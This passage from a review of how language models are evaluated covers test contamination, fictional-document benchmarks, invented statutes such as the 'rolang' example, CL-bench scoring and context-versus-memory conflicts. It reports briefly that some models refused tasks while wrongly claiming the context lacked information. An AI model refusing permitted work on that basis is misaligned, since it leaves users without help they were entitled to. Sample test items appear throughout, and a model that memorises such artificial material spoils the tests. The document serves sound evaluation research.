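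The scores with the right documents also fell, which is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues argue that the questions are as difficult as before because the chains of facts have the same structure. But GPT-5's score nearly halved in their test, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 3.4 points in the test by Tighidet and colleagues, who had people check the renamed documents. The two tests used different models, but part of the larger drop may come from faulty questions, such as any where the program missed a mention of a name.

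Removing leaked questions was meant to make differences between search systems easier to see. When GPT-5 wrote the answers, four RAG systems scored within 3 points of one another on the original HotpotQA questions and within 18 points on the renamed ones. With Claude, the range grew only from 9 to 11 points. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it shrank for all three models, from 17–19 points to 8–15. Each question in these small sets is worth more than a point, so a few answers can change the ranking.

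Liu and colleagues also told a model to write new questions about different facts that nobody could answer from memory. The three test models still answered between 18% and 53% of these without documents, so instructions to the question writer cannot replace a closed-book run. One question asked for the nationality of the director of the famous film *Pan's Labyrinth*, who is Mexican.

### How a published test wears out

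A test that passes this check may fail it a year later because of contamination. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily models memorize test questions. The researchers trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair had the same training, except that one was also trained on planted texts, including test questions with their answers. Some questions were planted more often than others, up to 256 times.

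For models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the test sets. The effect was weaker with more training text, and larger models needed fewer copies to memorize a question. Models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and remembered more when the texts appeared in the last quarter. Commercial models are usually larger and train on much more text, so the results do not show how soon any particular test will stop being useful.

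Memorizing some questions did not reliably help the models with other questions from the same test, or with the same questions in a new format. When Wei and colleagues planted multiple-choice versions of questions from the WinoGrande set, the models did worse on fill-in-the-blank versions of those questions than on questions they had never seen. A tester who rewords a few published questions may therefore see a low score and wrongly conclude that the model never trained on the test.

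A developer can estimate the effect of contamination more directly. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes adding some test questions to the training text and using the model's results on them to estimate how much memorization has raised its score. An outside tester cannot do this because they do not control the training text.

A model with web access can find a published test without having trained on it. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six sets of mostly medical questions to test systems that search the web repeatedly before answering. On one older set, MedMCQA, the system they studied most closely could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. They estimated that finding answers this way raised scores by up to 4%. In a smaller check, Google's Gemini Deep Research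 visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions.

Invented documents may be especially easy to find this way. A search for Dorvania's Copyright Act might return little except the published test, while a test question about a real disease would be mixed in with thousands of medical pages.

### What models learn from fictional documents

Publishing the documents can also weaken a test, even if the questions stay private. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) studied what models learn from invented documents. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events and expand each into a "fictsheet", a structured list of people, places, dates and causes. GPT-4o then wrote 15 documents from each fictsheet, including news reports, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, company manuals and blog posts. It also wrote 7,500 questions. The researchers removed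 duplicates and questions that GPT-4o could answer without the documents, which left 3,036.

They then further trained several small Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models never trained on the questions. In one experiment, the researchers used documents covering two-thirds of the events and held back the rest. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on four-option questions rose from 31.9% to 45.3% for the events in its training and from 30.5% to 43.4% for the events held back.

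Learning individual facts cannot explain most of this gain, since the model improved almost as much on events that were new to it. It seems to have learned general patterns, such as what answers in this kind of material tend to be like. Poor answer options probably helped too. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, and the model had originally chosen it in more than a quarter of the cases where its answer changed from wrong to right. The researchers also looked for names and words shared between the two groups of documents, but the overlap did not explain the improvement.

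Training on the fictsheets helped least, although the models memorized most of them. A fictsheet lists each fact in one fixed form, and a model can learn to reproduce that wording without being able to use the fact in an answer. The documents express the same facts in many ways, so memorizing one sentence is not enough to predict the next document. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that models depend on such patterns across texts more than people might expect.

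One weakness of their comparison is that the models saw each fictsheet many more times than each document, which encourages memorization. This happened because there were far fewer fictsheets, but fictional text always made up 5% of the mixture. Wei and colleagues found some support for the value of variety in a separate experiment with biographies. When the biographies appeared many times in training, their 8-billion-parameter model recalled personal details from a name alone better if it had seen paraphrases rather than exact copies.

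If the same is true of larger models, they could learn the facts of an invented case more effectively from news stories and blog posts about it than from a copy of the test file. Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether this would happen in commercial training, where the fictional text might make up 0.0005% of the training text or less.

### Keeping a test usable

Keeping the documents and questions private offers the most protection, because models cannot be trained on them or find them by search. But outsiders cannot check a private test for mistakes, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer. The *FictionalQA* results suggest that if the private documents come from the same generator as a published set, a model trained on the published set may do better on the private one without having seen it.

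Staged release, which *REPLIQA* used, lets outsiders check the published parts, but it protects a test only until the last part is out.

Generating new material avoids that deadline. Tighidet and colleagues can use their templates to produce new names and numbers for the same 100 documents. Liu and colleagues generated their version of 2WikiMultihopQA four times and found that each search system's scores were stable. However, new names do not hide the structure of a published template, and a model may have learned which steps each question requires. One version may also be harder than another, so a tester should run some of the same models on both before comparing scores.

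Recent events are another source of new material. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published in the 90 days before the researchers built it. Every model they tested scored below 2% closed-book, compared with up to 44.5% on BrowseComp. But people had to write and check each question, and the facts will eventually enter the training data of newer models.

A tester can combine these approaches by publishing the method and some sample documents, then generating a new private set for each round of testing. Every new model still needs its own closed-book run.

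## Giving a model an invented law to apply

A user who gives a model a statute usually wants to know how it applies to a particular person or company. To answer, the model has to find the relevant provision and work out whether the facts meet its conditions. An invented statute tests this skill without letting the model rely on real law from its training data.

Statutes work well for this method because they spell out their conditions, so a tester can derive the right answer instead of asking an expert. *OpenExempt* (2026), a framework for generating legal test questions, builds on computational law, in which researchers write statutes as computer programs. If a program can apply a statute, the tester can change a number in the statute and compute the new answer.

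Real statutes are poor test material because models' training data contains so many copies of them. Copyright does not cover U.S. federal statutes, and many websites reproduce them. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the text of 530 sections of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, without their headings or numbers. GPT-3 identified the correct one of the Code's 53 titles for 63% of the sections, and the exact section for 13%. When they gave it a section number and asked for the text, it never recited the text exactly, but produced convincing legislative prose, often about the wrong subject. GPT-3's partial recall of the Code could therefore affect its answers without making them reliable.

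*LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal reasoning tests, treats recalling a rule and applying it as separate skills. A lawyer has to recall the right rule for the jurisdiction, since California and New York may differ, and then apply it to the facts. Giving a model an invented rule tests only whether it can apply the rule.

### Real tax law, with and without the text

SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), a test published in 2020, has nine sections of the U.S. tax code and 376 short cases about taxpayers named Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dan. In 100 of the cases, the model has to work out how much tax somebody owes. In the other 276, it has to decide whether a statement follows from the facts and the law, for example that a certain paragraph applies to Alice in 2012. The set includes a translation of every statute and case into Prolog, a logic programming language, and the resulting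 program answers every question correctly. *OpenExempt* points out that the set is small because people had to write each case by hand.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 100 of the true-or-false cases, using several prompts, with and without the relevant statute. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Prompt | With the statute | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | 71% | 38% |
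| No solved examples, plus "Let's think step by step" | 65% | 49% |
| Four solved examples | 48% | 53% |
| Four solved examples, plus "Let's think step by step" | 60% | 48% |
| Ten solved examples with written reasoning | 57% | 57% |

The first row has by far the largest gap, 33 points, but 12 of those points come from an unusually low closed-book score, since a model without the statute should score about 50%. With other prompts, the statute helped less or not at all. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

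GPT-3's written reasoning shows where it went wrong in some cases. One question was whether Alice's relationship to her brother Bob fell under section 152(d)(2)(A). Without the statute's text in the prompt, GPT-3 wrote that paragraph (A) covered brothers and sisters and answered yes. Paragraph (A) covers children and their descendants, and siblings fall under (B). GPT-3 made similar mistakes when the prompt included the text. In another case, it correctly identified Alice as Bob's stepmother but placed her under (C), which covers parents and ancestors, instead of (D), which covers stepparents.

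The model might have made the mistake because it misread the paragraph letters or because it relied on its patchy memory of the tax code. Blair-Stanek and colleagues knew of no way to separate these causes using the real tax code, so they invented statutes.

### The "rolang" statute

They wrote a program that generates statutes made of nonsense definitions, with the same numbering as the U.S. Code. One of them, section 1001, defines the word "rolang" as follows:

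- (a) A rolang is any soultratessly or any parkinse.
- (b) A soultratessly is any oxideney or any chastiles.
- (c) A parkinse is any portle or any frestes.

The program then supplies one fact, that Alexis is a portle, and asks whether section 1001(b) applies to Alexis. The answer takes three steps.

1. Under (c), every portle is a parkinse, so Alexis is a parkinse.
2. Under (a), every parkinse is a rolang, so Alexis is a rolang.
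3. Subsection (b) covers only oxideneys and chastiles. Alexis reached "rolang" through (c), and no fact makes her an oxideney or a chastiles, so (b) does not apply.

Strictly speaking, Alexis could be an oxideney as well as a portle, but the test, like a law exam, assumes that the stated fact is complete.

GPT-3 correctly restated all three definitions, including the one that makes a portle a parkinse. It then wrongly concluded that section 1001(b) applied to Alexis because she was a portle.

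The program can make a statute wider, by listing more kinds of thing under each term, or deeper, by adding more layers of definitions. The "rolang" statute is two wide and two deep. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy with no solved examples and with two. The correct answer was "yes" half the time.

| Width | Depth | Number of definitions | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 78% | 100% |
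| 3 | 2 | 4 | 70% | 98% |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 69% | 97% |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 75% | 87% |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 75% | 81% |

A score of 78% overstates how well GPT-3 applied invented statutes. Blair-Stanek and colleagues counted 2,272 errors in 9,000 runs with nonsense words, and 2,204 of those errors were false positives, in which GPT-3 answered that a provision applied when it did not. The correct answer was "no" in half of the runs, and GPT-3 got nearly half of those wrong, but it got almost all of the "yes" questions right. A tester who asked only about provisions that did apply would have concluded that GPT-3 read statutes almost perfectly.

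Blair-Stanek and colleagues rewrote each statute as plain numbered sentences with the same definitions. GPT-3's overall accuracy barely changed, from 72.6% to 72.9%, so the legal format did not cause its errors. The wording of the question mattered much more. On the simplest statutes, GPT-3 was 77% accurate when asked "Is section 1001(b) applicable to Alexis?" and 52% accurate when asked "Is Alexis a rolang as per section 1001(b)?" Alexis is always a rolang under some part of the statute, so the second question combines a true statement with a reason that may be false. The researchers used the first wording for their main results.

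The two solved examples each quoted a provision and checked a person against its list. They helped so much that GPT-3 must already have been able to follow short definitions. Without prompting, it may not have checked them, or it may have taken "applicable" to mean something looser, like "relevant". But the examples did not prevent every error. When asked about section 1001(c)(2) of a more deeply nested statute, GPT-3 applied the definition in (b)(2). It had made the same kind of mistake with the tax code, but this statute was invented, so memory of a real law could not have caused the error.

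### Later models on altered tax law

These figures describe a model from 2022, and later models do much better on SARA. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) gave several later models all the statutes along with each case. On the true-or-false questions, accuracy ran from 83.5% for GPT-4o to 94.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Their test used nearly the whole set instead of the 100 cases that GPT-3 answered, so these scores are not exactly comparable with GPT-3's 71%. Computing the exact tax was harder. GPT-4o got it right in 10.4% of cases and GPT-5.1, the best model on this task, in 82.3%.

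The researchers also had the models translate each case into Prolog, then used a program to apply the statute. GPT-4o's accuracy on the tax calculations rose from 10.4% to 82.3%. It evidently understood most of the cases but could not reliably apply the rules and do the arithmetic itself. But translation lowered every model's score on the true-or-false questions.

SARA has been online since 2020, so newer models may have trained on it. To test this, Kordjamshidi and colleagues showed models an original SARA case among three reworded copies and asked them to pick the original. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 91% of the time and GPT-4o about 27%. A high score suggests that a model trained on SARA, but the model might also recognise the original because the machine-written copies read less naturally.

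As a stronger check, the researchers changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30%, changed the numbers in the statutes, or did both, and then used Prolog to compute the new answers. The table shows five models' accuracy on the true-or-false questions that involve numbers.

| Model | Original | Case altered | Statute altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
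| GPT-5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 85% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95% | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 82% | 81% | 84% |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination had substantially inflated the original scores. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the worst at recognising the original cases, and their scores barely fell, which fits this view.

The size of the drop is harder to explain by memory alone. Nine models scored between 95% and 99% on the originals, and all nine fell to between 83% and 86% when either the case or the statute changed. Their estimated contamination varied widely, so if memory were the whole cause, their losses should have varied too. Such similar scores suggest that the models missed many of the same questions, which may have been especially hard or had faulty official answers. A language model made the alterations, and people checked the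 new statutes but only some of the new cases. If an altered Prolog program did not match its English text, a model that read the English correctly would be marked wrong. The altered cases also included false statements in which the tax was only 1% to 5% off, and a small arithmetic error can make such a statement look true.

Most of the leading models' scores dropped less on the questions that ask for the tax, which contain no false amount for a model to accept. When both the case and the statute were altered, GPT-5 fell from 80% to 74% and Gemini 3 Pro from 81% to 73%, though GPT-5.1 fell from 82% to 66%. Rewording the non-numerical cases without changing their meaning made little difference to most models. These results suggest that newer models depend somewhat on having seen the original figures, but probably less than the largest drops imply.

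### Common rules, rare rules and rules no state has

Nonsense definitions and altered tax rates both depart from actual law. U.S. states provide a more natural comparison because they often settle the same legal question differently. Most will enforce a noncompete agreement, in which an employee promises not to join a competitor, if its terms are reasonable, but California voids nearly all such agreements. A tester could also invent a rule that no state has, such as one that enforces noncompetes only against employees who have worked for the company for at least seven years.

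In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Doyle and Tucker tested models on three kinds of legal rule. Most states follow a majority rule, few follow a minority rule, and none follows a hypothetical rule. The rules covered damages, hearsay (out-of-court statements offered as evidence) and noncompete agreements. For each subject, they wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts in which changing the rule changed the outcome. They told the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, and gave it one rule and one set of facts.

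The models did best on majority rules and worst on minority rules, with hypothetical rules in between. If performance depended only on how often a rule appears in training data, the models should have done worst on the hypothetical rules. Doyle and Tucker suggest that a common rule may interfere with an uncommon one that contradicts it.

Interference can explain why models did best on majority rules. In an extreme case of knowledge conflict, a model would ignore the supplied rule and always apply the majority rule, getting every majority question right and the others wrong. But hypothetical rules contradict the majority rule too, so interference alone does not explain why models did worse on minority rules than on hypothetical ones. Perhaps judgments and textbooks discuss the minority rule next to the majority rule and in similar words, so models associate its wording with the majority outcome.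 A new rule would have no such associations. This is plausible, but the ranking alone does not establish it.

Minority rules could also be harder to apply. Courts and legislatures wrote them, often with exceptions and vague terms, whereas researchers who invent a rule for a test have reason to keep it clear. Using the same facts with each rule controls only for the difficulty of the facts. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the questions to people who have never studied the subject. If those people also did worst on minority rules, difficulty would be the better explanation.

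Another weakness is the small number of sets of facts. Each subject has only 8 to 12, so a single set accounts for between 8 and 12.5 percentage points. Testing more models on the same sets does not solve this, because one badly worded set could mislead them all. The difference between minority and hypothetical rules, which is the finding hardest to explain without interference, rests on at most 36 sets of facts.

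The wrong answers could be better evidence than the scores. Suppose the majority rule in a damages case gives $40,000, the minority rule $25,000 and the hypothetical rule $10,000. If models told to use the minority rule usually answered "$40,000" when they were wrong, the majority rule would be interfering. If their wrong answers were scattered, the minority rule would more likely be hard to apply.

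Chess provides a similar case, with more test items. In atomic chess, a capture blows up the pieces around it. Co and Konuganti's *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* uses 200 positions in which the best move under ordinary rules is a severe blunder under atomic rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were given each position under both sets of rules. Their moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under ordinary rules, and more reasoning reduced the effect. Habits from ordinary chess probably contributed, since those habits do the most harm in these positions. But models have also seen far fewer games of atomic chess, so lack of practice could explain much of the effect.

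Doyle and Tucker also conclude that tests built on common legal materials probably overstate how well models reason about law. That conclusion holds even if the interference explanation is wrong, because a model can get a majority-rule question right without using the supplied rule. They recommend hypothetical rules, which are unlikely to appear in training data and resemble law school exam questions. Someone drafting a law for Dorvania should therefore check that no real jurisdiction already has the same rule.

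### CL-bench

The statutes and rules in these tests are short, while a user's documents may run to dozens of pages. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, released CL-bench in February 2026. Wu and colleagues used it to evaluate their trained models. Its 1,899 tasks are based on 500 long, unfamiliar contexts, and the input averages about 10,400 tokens and can reach 65,000. In one kind of task, the model reads about the legal system of a fictional country, including its precedents, and decides a case. Others involve new games, programming languages, product manuals or experimental data. In about half of the tasks, the model must build on its answers to earlier ones.

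Experts spent an average of 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They obtained material that models would not know in three ways:

- They invented it, for example by writing a country's laws from scratch.
- They changed real material, such as historical events, scientific definitions or technical specifications.
- They used real material that was obscure or very recent, such as new research findings and product manuals.

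Changed material can conflict with what a model learned in training, and some models may have already trained on the obscure or recent material. Only the first method avoids both problems.

For each task, the experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria on matters such as facts, calculations, completeness and format. GPT-5.1 judged whether each answer met them. A task counted as solved only if the answer met every criterion.

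In a closed-book run, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. This shows that the tasks as a whole require the documents, but the model could still have known much of the material. If a model had a 60% chance of meeting each criterion from general knowledge, independently of the others, it would meet all of an average task's 16.6 criteria only 0.02% of the time (0.6^16.6). The share of criteria that a model meets without the document would better measure its prior knowledge.

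With the documents, the ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The table shows results for five of them.

| Model | All tasks | Domain knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Data and simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 25.3% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 23.7% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 15.5% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 10.1% |
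| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 8.0% |

The tasks in the last column have the lowest scores, probably because they often require a model to work out a rule from data, while the other tasks mostly supply the rule. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only a little, from 21.2% to 23.7%. All the models did worse as the input grew longer.

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and one answer could have several faults. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failed answers ignored something in the context, 60% to 66% misused something in it, and 33% to 46% broke formatting instructions. At most 3.3% of failures were refusals, which usually cited a lack of information that was in the context. The stronger models tended to ignore less of the context but misused it about as often as the weaker ones.

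In one task, Gemini 3 Pro received the manual for a fictional drone delivery system. A user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini correctly refused to use the command. But its alternative plan left out the required request for airspace clearance, along with the drone's number and destination, and it met only two of the task's four criteria.

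Every model did better on the tasks about regulations, where it has to find and apply explicit provisions, than on the legal advice tasks. All the models solved more than 29% of the regulation tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max, the difference between the two groups was more than 25 percentage points. According to Dou and colleagues, the advice tasks are harder because the model has to identify the parties, weigh evidence and reason from general principles.

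The number of criteria per task may add to the gap. The advice tasks are in the domain knowledge category, which averages 16.7 criteria per task, and the regulation tasks are in the rule systems category, which averages 14.6. If a model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion, it would solve about 25% of tasks with 16.7 criteria and 30% of those with 14.6. That would explain about five points, so most of Qwen's gap must have another cause, unless the legal tasks are far from these averages.

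### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a result

A score of 23.7% does not mean that GPT-5.1 misunderstood three-quarters of the material. If an answer has to meet *n* independent criteria and meets each with probability *p*, the chance that it meets them all is *p*^*n*. At 92% per criterion and 16.6 criteria,

0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25,

so a model that gets 92% of the details right would solve only about a quarter of the tasks.

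Results on real criteria are not independent. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) reran GPT-5.1 on CL-bench and found that it met 76.0% of the criteria and solved 22.6% of the tasks. If the results were independent, a model that met 76% of the criteria would solve only about 1% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 solved far more because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, so it met every criterion in others. Tasks with few criteria are also easier to solve completely.

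In 281 of the failed tasks, the answer missed only one criterion, so allowing one miss would have raised the score from 22.6% to about 37%. About three-quarters of these misses concerned how the answer had to be written or checked, not the facts in it. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which a model has to record anomalies in a stream of events. The model may notice that an event number is missing but fail to add the exact warning label required by the document, a label the user's question does not mention.

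Zhong and colleagues call such requirements "specifications". They classify 55.4% of all the criteria as specifications and 22.6% as tests of factual content, and leave the rest unclassified because their two classifiers disagreed. The largest group of specifications covers validation checks and edge cases, which in a statute could include exceptions that decide who wins. A low score on specifications can therefore reflect legal mistakes as well as untidy formatting.

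In another experiment, the researchers had GPT-5.1 list the document's requirements, write an answer, check it against the list and fix any violations. This raised its score to 28.1%. When they gave it lists from other tasks, it did worse than with no list, so the requirements themselves must have helped, not just the extra work. Twelve other methods, including several ways of searching the document, raised the score by no more than a point. GPT-5.1 could usually identify the requirements when told to look for them, much as GPT-3 could follow definitions after seeing two solved examples.

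All-or-nothing scoring suits work in which one error makes the whole answer useless, such as a tax return with the wrong total. But it also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected just 1% of criteria, independently, about 15% of perfect answers would fail. When Dou and colleagues had people check 100 of GPT-5.1's judgments, more than 90% were accurate, so an effect of this size is possible.

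Scores for newer models are scarce. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page lists just one, MiniMax M3, at 20.5%, which is below GPT-5.1's original result. Newer models still lose many points under this kind of scoring in another test. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored models on 615 business questions, once with partial credit and once counting only complete answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% with partial credit and 50.9% on complete answers, while the older GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.9% and 13.2%. Counting only complete answers widened the gap between the two models from 24 points to 38.

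## When a model doubts the document

A model can understand a document and still not use it. It may answer from memory because the document contradicts what it learned in training, or distrust the document because the text looks fake. Either can lower the test score of a model that reads well.

### Measuring a contradiction

To study contradictions, researchers create a knowledge conflict on purpose. With the United States Copyright Act of 1909, the procedure would be as follows.

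1. The tester asks the model closed-book how many categories of work section 5 listed, several times and in different words, and keeps the question only if the model reliably answers 14.
2. The tester changes 14 to 23 in the text of the Act, along with everything that depends on the number.
3. The tester gives the model the altered Act in a new conversation and asks again.
4. The tester counts the answers that follow the document (23), those that follow memory (14) and those that do neither, such as another number or a refusal.

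Dorvania's Copyright Act would not work here, because the model learned nothing about Dorvania in training that the document could contradict. An invented fact is useful only if the model fails the closed-book run, while an altered fact requires the model to pass it. A wrong answer about the Dorvanian Act usually indicates a reading failure. But if the model answers "14" after reading the altered Act, it may only have given the answer it learned in training instead of the one in the document.

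The "neither" group can be large. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examined 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading misleading passages. The models repeated the planted name in 59.6% of the answers and gave the right answer from memory in only 4.3%. The other 36.2% were different wrong answers. A tester who assumed that every answer not taken from the document came from memory would have overestimated the share of answers from memory about ninefold.

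The closed-book run should use the same reasoning setting as the run with the document. Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that this helps models recall even simple facts that they otherwise almost never produce. If the tester turns reasoning on only for the run with the document, the model may recall facts that the tester had counted as unknown after the closed-book run.

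Editing a document can also cause failures unrelated to the conflict. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, controlled for this with three more versions of each scientific paper they altered. One paraphrased the key passage without changing the answer, one deleted it, and one added irrelevant text of the same length. If a model handles the paraphrase and the irrelevant text well but fails when the answer changes, editing alone probably didn't cause the failure.

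### Why the early results disagreed

In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced names in real passages and found that models often kept their original answers. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) includes one of the altered passages, in which the British fashion designer Mary Quant replaces Saint Peter as guardian of the gates of heaven. It reports that models in the 2021 work kept up to 20% of their original answers on Natural Questions and up to 75% on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

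Jian Xie and colleagues (2023) objected that replacing a name leaves an incoherent passage, so they had a language model write the counter-evidence from scratch. One passage makes Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France, and supports this with a government website and a royal palace. Models gave up their original answers more often when the false evidence was coherent.

Kortukov and colleagues reversed the experiment by taking questions that a model got wrong without a document and giving it a real document with the right answer. For example, a model that answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873 received a passage saying he caught cholera. Three open models, tested on six question sets, kept their old answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. On average, the smallest Llama 2 model kept its old answer 1.6% of the time, switched to the right answer 77.0% of the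 time, and gave a new wrong answer 21.3% of the time. Its errors therefore came far more often from misreading the document than from relying on memory.

This result is good news for anyone who uses documents to correct a model's mistakes, but it does not show that documents easily override facts a model has learned. Many of the wrong closed-book answers were probably guesses, which should be easier to override than a fact that appeared thousands of times in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found some support for this with false statements about films, books and people. In one setup, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false statement 83.0% of the time when its closed-book answer had been wrong and 56.6% when it had been right. The other four models showed no reliable difference.

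When a model in the experiments by Kortukov and colleagues kept its old answer, that answer often appeared somewhere in the document. One model, without a document, answered "Beyoncé" when asked who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show. It gave the same answer when shown a document that named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. Depending on the question set, the old answer appeared in 32% to 88% of the documents where the small Llama 2 model kept it, compared with 5% to 28% of all the documents.

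To test whether the old answer's presence was the cause, the researchers added it after the document, labelled "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, this raised the share of retained answers from 0.4% to 12.0%. But masking the old answer where it already appeared lowered the share by less than two points. It also did not make the models more accurate overall, because they often gave a different wrong answer. The models apparently found some of these passages hard to read even when the old answer was masked. A tester who changes 14 to 23 should still search the Act for any other 14 that the model could mistake for the answer.

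The kind of fact matters too. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least persuasive about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than how well known it was. This is surprising because a model has the most reason to rely on a document when its own information may be out of date. Jeripity Venkata found instead that fame predicted resistance, while the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, did not. But these questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and people may edit an entry even when the facts haven't changed.

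Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that settle a conflict between context and memory, focusing on attention heads, which move information from one part of a text to another. Some heads seemed to promote facts from the context, and others facts from memory. However, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the conflict, so adjusting one head may not reliably make a model follow its documents.

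### How the task changes the result

Most of these experiments asked models to answer from a passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflict the same and changed the task. They first asked each model whether it accepted various answers to a question, and treated an answer as the model's belief only if the model consistently accepted it and rejected the alternatives. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believed that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

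In one task, the model had to copy the sentence that answered the question. This required almost no knowledge, and the conflict made little difference. In two other tasks, the researchers told the model to use only the passage or only its own knowledge. The table shows how often Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B gave the answer the instruction called for.

| Instruction | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible contradiction with an explanation | Implausible contradiction |
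|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passage | 87.4% | 70.2% | 85.5% | 41.6% |
| Use only your own knowledge | 76.7% | 25.7% | 4.1% | 48.4% |

The explanation, which gave reasons for the contradicting answer, helped the model when it was supposed to answer from the passage and misled it when it was supposed to answer from memory. The model still relied partly on memory when told not to, and relied heavily on the passage when told to ignore it.

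OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a newer and stronger model, had the same problem. When told to use its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its knowledge.

The drop to 33.7% is less serious than it looks because Sun and colleagues took the plausible contradictions from question sets in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer. When GPT-5.2 failed to follow the instruction, it did not necessarily replace a true answer with a false one.

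More forceful instructions did not solve the problem. The researchers tried "Try to answer based on...", a neutral version, and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use...". The strongest wording raised the average score of one small open model, Mistral-7B, from 45.7 to 49.5, but lowered that of another, OLMo2-7B, from 45.2 to 30.8. Contradicting passages still generally caused trouble with all three wordings.

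Jeripity Venkata found that wording had much larger effects. The contradicting document was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Some prompts contained only this sentence and the question. Others first showed the model its own closed-book answer as an earlier turn in the conversation, then introduced the sentence as a new source that disagreed. A third kind told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often five models gave the false answer about well-known subjects (those with the most Wikipedia page views).

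| Model | Document and question only | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 27.3% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 appear to accept almost anything in the first column and to be very hard to mislead in the last, mostly because they did what the prompt implied. A sentence placed directly before a question looks like material for the answer, while a warning about errors indicates which source to reject. When instructed to answer only from the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time.

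The last column is based on only 33 questions per model. The experiment also did not limit its questions to those a model could answer correctly without the document. Across famous and obscure subjects together, closed-book accuracy ranged from 39.6% to 62.0%, so a model that accepted a false sentence often could not have answered correctly without it.

GPT-5.5 rejected nearly all the false sentences when told to use its own knowledge, but GPT-5.2 accepted most of the plausible passages. This probably has more to do with the evidence each was given than with differences between the models. A bare claim about a famous film is easier to reject than a full passage that gives a credible answer to a disputed question.

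A tester therefore has to choose wording that suits the purpose of the test. Any of these three questions could accompany the altered 1909 Act.

| Question | What it tests | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
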